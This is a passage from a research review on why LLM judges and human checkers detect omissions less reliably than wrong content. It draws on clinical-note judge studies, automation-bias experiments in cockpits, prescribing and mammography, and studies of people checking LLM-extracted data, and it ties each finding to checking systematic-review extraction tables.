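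Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and a good extraction has few missing items. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9%. However, all the models date from 2025 or earlier. An ordinary file-comparison program could have done the whole task perfectly, but it can't compare a trial report with an extraction table, because the table condenses and rearranges the report.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

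The most detailed test of models as checkers comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. A common safeguard is a second model, called a judge, that compares the note with the transcript and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges detect omissions. The judge's task is closer to data extraction than the word-list tasks are, because the judge checks a shorter record against a long source and nothing marks where an item is missing.

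Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew to be complete, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed materially from the corresponding transcripts. So they extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match, and made a flawed copy with a single error. This produced 500 pairs. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main evaluation used 495 of these pairs.

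They then built eight judges by varying three things. The prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. The judge returned either a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it once, or ran it eight times and combined the answers. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with reasoning off.

The main measure was paired discrimination, defined as the probability that a judge scores the flawed note below its complete version, plus half the probability of a tie. Random guessing gives 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

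Even the four judges instructed to look for omissions scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The other four had no such instruction, so their poor scores are unsurprising.

In practice, a judge sees one note without a complete version to compare it with. Tested this way, the judge with the best paired score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two others flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission but also about 32% of the complete ones.

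The result partly depends on the model. When Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap between omissions and other errors remained. The designs scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, against 0.95 and 0.96 on other errors. But one design flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and less than 4% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues could not turn off the Gemini model's reasoning, so either the model or the reasoning may explain the improvement.

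### Remedies that failed

The first three remedies were the three design choices: asking about completeness, using a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and combining eight runs. Each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average, but none made the judge usable on single notes. The completeness question mostly made judges flag more notes of both kinds, and the numerical score made them flag fewer of both.

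Changing the prompt's wording helped a little more. One judge, which its developers already used in production, had a prompt stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered its detection of omissions slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, so the judge still missed about three-quarters of them. The false-alarm rate was unchanged at 12.1% of complete notes.

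Finally, Fox and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main trial, the gains disappeared on consultations that the program hadn't seen. But the judges ran with reasoning off during the search, and this mattered. An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, which is hard to do without reasoning.

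### Listing the facts and then checking each one

Two methods worked better. One is a pipeline of separate steps. A model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. A third marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

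The other method uses the prompt that GEPA generated, with reasoning on. The model does the listing and checking in a single call and returns a score, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| Method | Paired discrimination: added or altered content | Paired discrimination: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
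| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight runs | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods still miss most omissions, but they do better on the critical ones. The pipeline flagged 40% of the notes that lacked a critical fact, and the GEPA prompt flagged 59%. The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, so a person can check it directly, whereas the prompt returns only a number. At one note per consultation, the pipeline cost about 45 cents a note and the prompt about 5 cents.

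The list of facts explains only part of the pipeline's advantage. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. When Fox and colleagues added the list to its prompt but still asked for one overall score, it reached 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

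One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the overall score. On average, the pipeline found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same verdicts, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A threshold on the overall score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while a rule based on absent critical facts caught 20.6%. An extraction table could likewise score 95% for completeness while missing the only serious harm in a trial.

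Reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still well below the pipeline's. The GEPA prompt depended on reasoning even more. With reasoning off, the prompt caught at most 7.7% of omissions at any threshold that kept false alarms to 10% or less.

One objection is that the pipeline resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. They partly answer this by testing a cruder method that also checks facts one by one, but uses different prompts and a different model to extract them. This method scored 0.82 on omissions, so the benefit doesn't depend on their particular pipeline. However, it was useless for flagging notes, because it listed about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no normal note would contain, and so flagged nearly every complete note.

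A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician was a co-author of the paper, and ten selected disagreements are a small sample.

The published rates did not hold for real notes. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that an earlier study had verified. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 and 22% of the notes in which that study had found nothing wrong. The GEPA prompt flagged 85% and 44% of these groups, respectively. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier study missed. With its threshold reset on the real notes, the prompt caught 32% of the 87 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Anyone using such a checker on extraction tables would need to calibrate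 it on their own material.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

The test was hard to build because about a third of the facts in the complete clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the researchers' checks.

In 57 notes, they also deliberately made a different kind of omission, deleting the main statement of a fact but leaving a full restatement elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The GEPA prompt flagged four (7%), about as often as it flagged complete notes.

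Both methods fail here because they check whether the note contains the fact anywhere. It does, so "present" is correct, but the fact is missing from the place where a reader would look for it. In 55 of the 61 cases of this kind in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

A buried fact is harder to excuse in an extraction table than in such a note, where a reader who takes the time will still find it. Suppose the table for the migraine trial has no row for liver injury, but a free-text cell on dropouts mentions one person who left because of liver injury. A model asked whether the table mentions liver injury should say yes. The meta-analysis of serious adverse events would still lack the case, because it takes its numbers from the adverse-event rows. A checking model should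 therefore look for each fact in the cell or row where it belongs.

### Deciding which facts matter

Any method that starts from the source requires deciding which facts the record should contain. When Fox and colleagues set the pipeline to flag missing facts of moderate importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the complete notes, because good notes often leave out moderately important facts.

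In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use clinicians' past summaries to decide what a new summary should include. They collected the doctors' notes and a clinician-written summary for each of 5,000 hospital admissions, then used a language model to label which sentences in the notes the summary reflected. They trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician is to include its content. A language model then checks whether an AI-written summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the system lists any the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

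For 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from this system and from one in which a language model judged importance instead. They didn't know which system had produced which candidate. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary as omissions, compared with 3.3 of the alternative's.

More than half of the omissions OmitEHR proposed were worth a clinician's attention. The study doesn't show what share of all omissions OmitEHR found, because nobody counted those that neither system proposed. It also doesn't compare listing with asking an open question, because both systems worked through the source sentences.

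A review team could train a model on old extraction tables to produce a similar ranking, but the model would also learn the gaps in those tables. If earlier reviewers rarely extracted harms from supplements, it would rank those harms low. The review protocol is a better guide because it states in advance what to collect. Using the protocol, a checking model could treat every serious adverse event as required, whatever earlier reviewers did.

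### A model as checker of an extraction table

One small study, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, used a real extraction table. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a human reviewer's extraction from ten sources, first as it stood and then with deliberate errors added.

Claude found 2 of the 39 planted errors. It corrected one of ten wrong publication dates and identified one of four random passages. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's objective, as well as the whole columns and rows that the researchers had swapped. In several cases it cited page numbers to support incorrect content.

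All of these errors were visible in the table, so the study can't show whether omissions are harder to catch. It does show that a model can fail badly at catching visible errors, which are supposedly easier. The set-up was demanding, with five documents and many fields in a single prompt, and the model dates from 2024.

The first check, on the unaltered table, comes closer to a search for omissions. Claude proposed 38 additions to the key findings, and a person would have had to read them all to find the eight that the researchers thought might be useful. Most of the others were already in the table, and four contained text that didn't come from the source in question.

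### What this means for a second model as checker

These results are evidence against giving a second model the report and the table and asking whether anything is wrong or missing. A better design would have the model list the adverse events, outcomes and subgroups in the report before it sees the table. The model would then look for each item in the row where it belongs and give a person the names of any that are missing. The values in the table would need a separate check. Fox and colleagues' pipeline was worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, because adding an invented statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts.

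None of these studies tested that design on trial reports. It might work better there than on clinical notes, because a protocol specifies much of what belongs in the table. It could also work worse, because the second model has to produce a complete list, and Tan and D'Souza found that models left out a larger share of results when papers contained more of them. If neither model can read the supplement, the liver injury will be missing from both the table and the list.

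The size of the gap between detecting wrong items and detecting missing ones is also uncertain for current models. Fox and colleagues ran their eight basic judges with reasoning off, and the models in AbsenceBench are more than a year old. However, on the subset of the clinical-note tests where Fox and colleagues tried reasoning, detection improved for both missing content and added or altered content, and the gap widened.

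These results also can't replace tests on people. In the studies that Fox and colleagues collected, human reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, and in one study physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

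## Experiments with pilots and clinicians who relied on automated aids

Psychologists first tested how well people check fallible machines in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and medical researchers later ran similar experiments with prescribing software and mammograms. People with an aid missed many of the problems it failed to flag, and they missed more than people without an aid in every experiment that compared the two. They also acted on many of the aid's false alarms, in some experiments more often than they missed unflagged problems. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people are more likely to miss a problem when an aid fails to flag it, but they give little reason to think that people catch the errors an aid displays.

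### Missed events and wrong instructions in the cockpit

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, trace the term "automation bias" to a study of pilots in a simulated flight by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others. The pilots made errors of omission, failing to act when the automation gave no prompt, and errors of commission, following the automation when it was wrong.

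People miss events even without an automated aid, so a study in which every pilot has one can't show that the aid caused the misses. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that included a comparison group without the aid. Each student flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. The main task was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. Students also watched a map and some gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events.

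Half the students also had an aid that announced the events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed them. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, which would mean 35% missed, but the group's total score only adds up with the 2.44.)

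The aid made people miss events. But the students did worse on wrong instructions than on unannounced events. If a wrong instruction corresponds to a wrong value in an extraction table, and an unannounced event to a missing row, this result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The students underestimated the aid but still relied on it too heavily. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Warning checkers that language models make mistakes may therefore not help much. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions did make fewer errors of both kinds, but it's hard to say whether suspicion made them more careful, because the students who checked most would also have noticed the most wrong instructions.

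Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

Skitka then investigated whether people follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the gauges or because they look but trust the computer more. In three questionnaire studies, her team described a problem in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear plant, and stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were (99%, 80% or 50%). When given both sources, people mostly followed the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer. They also leaned towards whichever source recommended doing something, especially if doing nothing seemed dangerous. Skitka concluded that the students in the flying task had probably not looked at the gauges.

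If that's right, displaying the source passage next to each extracted value should help checkers catch wrong values, but not missing rows. But the questionnaires were hypothetical and participants weren't flying an aircraft while they answered, so people may behave less sensibly under a heavier workload. Lyell and colleagues also cite later experiments in which some people followed a wrong aid after viewing all the information that contradicted it.

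### Second crew members, training and accountability

Review teams worried about errors usually add a second person. Skitka's team tested whether this helps by giving the flying task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The task again included six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

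Participants missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same conclusion in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. A parallel study of pilots flying in pairs found the same two kinds of error, but it included no solo pilots for comparison.

This is discouraging for teams that would have two people check the same machine-made table, because both would see the same entries and the same gaps. It is much less relevant to double extraction, because the crew members in these experiments did not work independently of each other.

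The crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. They taught a third group about the two errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Only the lessons about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Students who had the lessons followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those who had to check and 3.84 among those who could check but didn't have to. The lessons had no effect on the number of unannounced events that students missed.

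Of all the cockpit results, this one most strongly supports the idea that silent failures are harder to deal with. A plausible reason is that a trained person can use a wrong instruction as a cue to look at the gauge, but has to watch constantly to catch an unannounced event. Similarly, a reminder to verify each value in an extraction table prompts the checker to consult the study report for each entry, but not to look for values missing from the table.

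Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this could simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If reviewers do the same, their honest recollection of finding a value in an article isn't strong evidence that it was there.

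Reviews of this literature disagree about remedies. Ethical Psychology (2026) reproduces the abstract of a systematic review by Goddard and colleagues. The abstract lists training and an emphasis on users' accountability among the factors that reduce automation bias in clinical decisions, along with features of the software, such as where advice appears on the screen and whether the software gives information or a recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

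The crew experiment suggests one way to reconcile them, since training there reduced one type of error but did not change the other. The training did not prevent the first type, which still occurred at a rate of 43%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, to receive either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that the course didn't make them immune to the errors, but that the trial can't show whether it helped because every physician had taken it.

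### Prescribing with missing and false alerts

The flying task had no baseline for wrong instructions, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had a baseline for both kinds of error. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription among several safe ones, so the researchers could count how often the medical students missed the dangerous drug and how often they needlessly left out a safe one, with and without alerts.

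Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% when the software flagged it, and 77.8% when the software failed to flag it. They needlessly left out a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts, 5.3% with correct alerts, and 64.3% when the software raised a false alarm about it.

When the software was wrong, students missed dangerous drugs more often than they obeyed false alarms. The difference was 13.5 percentage points, but it was statistically significant only in scenarios where the researchers had interrupted the students. False alarms had a larger effect on what students did, raising the error rate by about 57 points compared with working without alerts, while missing alerts raised it by about 29. Students still missed more dangerous drugs in total because they were already bad at spotting them without alerts.

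A review team extracting data needs both the total number of errors, to know how many mistakes will remain in its table, and the change from baseline, to know how many of those the aid caused.

One problem with the design is that the missing alert and the false alarm always occurred in the same scenario. Every scenario had exactly one real error, and a student who had just dealt with an alert may have felt that the search was over. The 77.8% could overstate how often people miss errors when an aid is silent. Similarly, a checker who has found two wrong numbers in an extraction table might feel that the job is done, but that would be an effect of the errors found, in addition to any effect of the gap.

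The same figures show why an aid with these faults can still be worth having. Suppose that the software fails to flag one dangerous drug in ten, and that students behave as they did in the experiment. They would miss 0.9 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 77.8%, or about 15%, of dangerous drugs, compared with 49% without alerts. On these assumptions, the software would have to fail to flag nearly 60% of dangerous drugs before students did better without it. But at a failure rate of one in ten, the software would also have missed about half of the drugs that students missed. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias. People may therefore check a more reliable aid less, so the calculation is probably too optimistic about very good software.

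The prescribing system also logged when students opened its drug reference, which contained what they needed to catch every error. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a follow-up analysis, used these logs and left out the interrupted scenarios. In scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 18% when they had correct alerts, and 27% when they had incorrect ones. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when no software was checking.

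Opening the right page helped, but many students still made errors. When alerts were incorrect, about 46% of students who read the page on the dangerous drug still prescribed it, and about 46% of those who read the page on the safe drug after a false alarm still left it out. Because these rates were almost the same, any extra difficulty in catching silent failures probably arises earlier, when nothing prompts a person to open the right page.

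### Mammograms in which the aid missed a cancer

Checking an extraction is more like breast screening than flying, because in both checking and screening an expert searches a complex source at their own pace. In breast screening, a computer marks suspicious areas on the X-ray, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues found in a case study that such a system led some readers to make fewer errors on some cases and other readers to make more. Earlier studies that looked only at averages had found a benefit or no effect.

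The harmful effects could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, which makes complacency an unsatisfying explanation. Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways in which a reader could come to miss a cancer that the computer hasn't marked:

- The reader searches less. Misplaced trust could cause this, but so could the time and concentration that the reader has spent explaining away false marks elsewhere in the image.
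- The reader finds something suspicious, sees that the computer hasn't marked it, and changes the decision from recall to no recall. The screening procedure forbade this.
- The reader becomes less cautious about borderline features, and waits for a mark before taking them seriously.

Only the first of these errors is a failure to look. In the invented migraine trial, a checker might read about the liver injury in the supplement, notice that the table has no row for it, and assume the model was right to leave it out. Or the checker might see a mildly abnormal liver test and decide that it can't be important because the model left it out. Telling checkers to read the supplement would not fix either problem. They would also need a rule for which findings get a row, and they would have to be able to apply it without considering what the model did.

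The best recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), separates the AI's two kinds of error. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, read the same cases with it. The researchers chose cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

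Readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their median specificity on cases with a false mark rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Experienced readers seem to have been misled by missing marks but not by false ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest developers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks.

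This result supports the hypothesis more strongly than any other in these experiments, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. Readers may just have become more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as they did in these two groups of cases. Practice could have had this effect, because all the readers worked without AI first and with it second. The AI could also have had this effect if it made readers less cautious about borderline features in general, as Alberdi and colleagues propose.

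The eye-tracking data don't settle whether readers missed cancers because they searched less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. The lead researcher, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interprets this as reduced search effort. That may be true, but a 6% drop seems small beside the fall in sensitivity, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. The length of each fixation also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but the conference abstract by Taib and colleagues reports this for false marks, whereas AuntMinnie reports it for missed cancers.

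Marks did slow reading. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of those marks were correct, but the result fits the idea that marks take up attention, which would be a drawback of using a model that guesses rather than leaving gaps.

Radiologists are not always so good at rejecting wrong output. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the supposed AI's rating was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

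Experienced radiologists rejected false marks in one experiment but often accepted false ratings in the other. The type of output may explain this. A radiologist can check a mark by inspecting the place it points to, but checking a rating means rating the image again with a number already in mind. In data extraction, a wrong event count is more like a mark, provided the checker knows which table cell it came from, while a judgement such as "low risk of bias" is more like a rating.

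Both experiments used an unrealistic number of errors, so they can't show whether AI does harm in practice. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Readers may well do worse on the cancers that AI misses and still find more cancers overall.

### Two explanations and what they predict

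Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both errors to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people withdraw attention from the one that a machine seems to be handling, and simple practice doesn't prevent this. The students in the flying task fit this account well, since steering took up most of their attention and they had an aid to monitor the gauges.

If the account holds for extraction, checkers should miss more when they have other work to do, which could include checking the displayed values. A checker who has to verify 120 completed cells has less time to read the supplement. Missing rows should therefore be hardest to catch in long tables, even for a diligent checker.

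In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) emphasize how hard it is to check the machine. They reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, to test the common view that automation bias is limited to multitasking. They also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was complicated to verify.

This account predicts a different pattern of errors in an extraction table. Checkers should catch a wrong count when they can compare it with one cell, and do worse on an invented subgroup result, a false "not reported" or a missing row, all of which require a search. Detection would then depend on how much effort a check takes, and checkers would miss omissions mainly because finding them takes more. The formal argument about lists supports the same conclusion, since it also depends on how much a checker has to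 search.

The prescribing experiment doesn't fit either account neatly. The students relied heavily on the alerts even though they had no competing task except in the interrupted scenarios, which supports Lyell and Coiera's account. But they made no more of these errors with eight drugs to check than with three, though checking eight should have taken much more effort. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their harder scenarios weren't hard enough, because error rates without alerts hardly changed either.

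*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises another analysis of the same experiment, which found that students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced *lower* mental load than those who caught them. This is a problem for any theory in which overload causes the errors. The finding makes more sense if load is partly a result of checking, so that people who don't check experience less of it.

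Software that links each extracted value to its source could help separate the two accounts. If the effort of checking matters more, links should reduce the number of wrong values that checkers accept but have little effect on how many missing rows they overlook. If attention matters more, checkers could overlook either more or fewer missing rows. The links would give them more time to read the study report, but would also direct them to the passages the model used and away from those it did not use.

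### How well the results transfer to data extraction

The table shows how often people made each error in the experiments that measured both. For mammograms, the figures come from the median sensitivity and specificity, and "wrong action" means recalling a woman who had no cancer.

| Experiment | Real problem missed, aid silent | Real problem missed, no aid | Wrong action after a false prompt | Same wrong action, no aid |
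|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: students alone | 41% | 3% | 65% | No comparison |
| Skitka: students alone or in pairs | 31% | No comparison | 54% | No comparison |
| Lyell and colleagues: prescribing | 78% | 49% | 64% | 7% |
| Taib and colleagues: mammograms | 61% | 29% | 61% | 79% |

Neither kind of error was consistently more common. Students in the flying task made more errors in response to false prompts, while those in the prescribing task made more when the aid gave no prompt. Mammogram readers had the same error rate for both, though only the absence of AI marks appeared to hurt their performance. In every row of the table, people took the wrong action in response to false prompts more than half the time, which is worrying if checkers are expected to catch most visible errors.

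False prompts may be a poor stand-in for wrong values. A person who gets a false alarm has to respond, sometimes within seconds, and must decide to disobey it. A wrong count in a cell needs no immediate response, and comparing it with the article is the checker's main job. That should help checkers catch the error, as the attention account predicts. But students in the flying task followed most of the wrong instructions, even though they could check each one with a glance at a gauge.

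Silent events are also only loosely comparable to missing rows, because the gauge, the dangerous drug and the cancer were all in front of the person, while the liver injury was in the supplement. People who missed 41% of events in plain view would presumably miss more if they had to search for them.

People checking extracted study data would miss more without an aid than the students in the cockpit task did, so an aid could add fewer misses. Unaided students missed 3% of the gauge and map events, and the miss rate was 38 percentage points higher when the aid failed to flag them. Unaided students missed 49% of dangerous drugs, and the rate was 29 points higher when the software gave no alert. For a harm that appears only in a supplement, the unaided miss rate might be so high that a model's table could hardly raise it.

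Checkers have more time to correct an oversight than the participants did. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and participants could then no longer respond, but a checker who remembers the supplement an hour later can still go back and read it.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A reviewer who verifies a colleague's extraction may therefore run much the same risks as one who verifies a model's.

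## Experiments in which people checked machine-written text against its source

In the experiments with pilots, prescribers and mammogram readers, people had to act on a warning or on the lack of one. A few newer studies are closer to data extraction, because people read a finished text or table and looked for mistakes. The two that allow a rough comparison found that people caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the samples were small and neither study used an extraction table. The best-controlled study of people checking extracted data tested only wrong values.

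### Checking extracted answers with three kinds of help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 members of the public to check data that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

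About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced these by asking the model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and editing the results to match the correct answers in format and detail. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

Each group of 54 people had a different kind of help. The first could open the whole article, the second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

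| Help | Seconds per judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | About 41% | About 2% |

The last two columns follow from the averages that Irons and colleagues report. Accepting a correct answer raises both a group's accuracy and its acceptance rate. Rejecting a wrong answer raises only its accuracy, and accepting one raises only its acceptance rate. So if 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is 50% + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6. The explanation group was 80.8% accurate and accepted 86.5% of answers, so it caught 50% + (80.8% − 86.5%) / 0.6, or about 41%, of the wrong ones.

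The explanation group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Most answers were correct, and people with explanations rarely rejected a correct one. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for an extraction with fewer errors. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the rates in the table held, the explanation group would be right about 95% of the time and the whole-article group about 90%. But the explanation group would accept 59% of the wrong answers, and the whole-article group 26%.

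People checked each answer about 13 seconds faster when they were given passages instead of the whole article. They caught slightly more wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. The share of wrong answers caught minus the share of correct answers rejected was about 65 percentage points in both groups, so the passages seem to have made people faster and more likely to reject answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

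### Why the explanations did harm

Irons and colleagues interpret the result using older research on automation, in which systems that fetch information tend to help people, while systems that also recommend a decision can make people disengage and miss errors. The explanation group trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more than the other groups did, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3. All three groups were about equally confident in their own judgements, so asking checkers how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

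The set-up also gave people good reason to defer to the explanations. Participants read in the instructions that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. It was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants in this group could not open the article to check. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model's explanation replaces the source. An explanation shown beside the source might mislead people less.

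The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location, but on lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that when an answer is hard to check, people accept it to avoid the effort, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

Review teams could do better than these participants, because professional reviewers care more about the data and know how study reports are organised. They could also do worse, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles that a participant had rushed through or judged without opening the help often enough, while a review team has no such filter for a tired colleague who approves a table without opening the study report.

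### What the experiment left untested

None of the planted errors was an omission. Every field had an answer in every article, and every wrong answer displayed false content. The results therefore don't show whether people would notice a false "not reported", an incomplete list or a missing row.

The correct answer about threats to the capercaillie included predators and changes in spring weather. In the wrong answer, the model replaced the whole list with logging, road traffic and feral pigs. The list would have been well suited to testing whether people notice omissions, and an answer that kept predators but left out the weather changes would have been a harder test.

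Passages would probably help less with omissions, because the software chose them by matching the words of the answer and the name of its field. It therefore tended to pick paragraphs about what the model had already extracted, and a missing row has no answer or field name to match. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study by Butcher and others, in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people who searched the full text but missed more of the key information.

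### Drafted replies to patients

The most direct human comparison for omissions is a study in which Biro and others planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors.

The rates were equal because the physicians were bad at catching both kinds of error. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by the medical education site PcMED Project, describes the planted problems as factual errors or harmful omissions and reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. As in the cockpit experiments, people did not always correct errors in plain view.

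The study was probably too small to rule out a moderate difference between the rates at which physicians catch factual errors and omissions. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. Together with the two-thirds figure, this implies that about 20 physicians took part, of whom five to seven would have caught any given error. If physicians in general catch 35% of factual errors and 25% of omissions, the expected difference in a group of 20 is two people.

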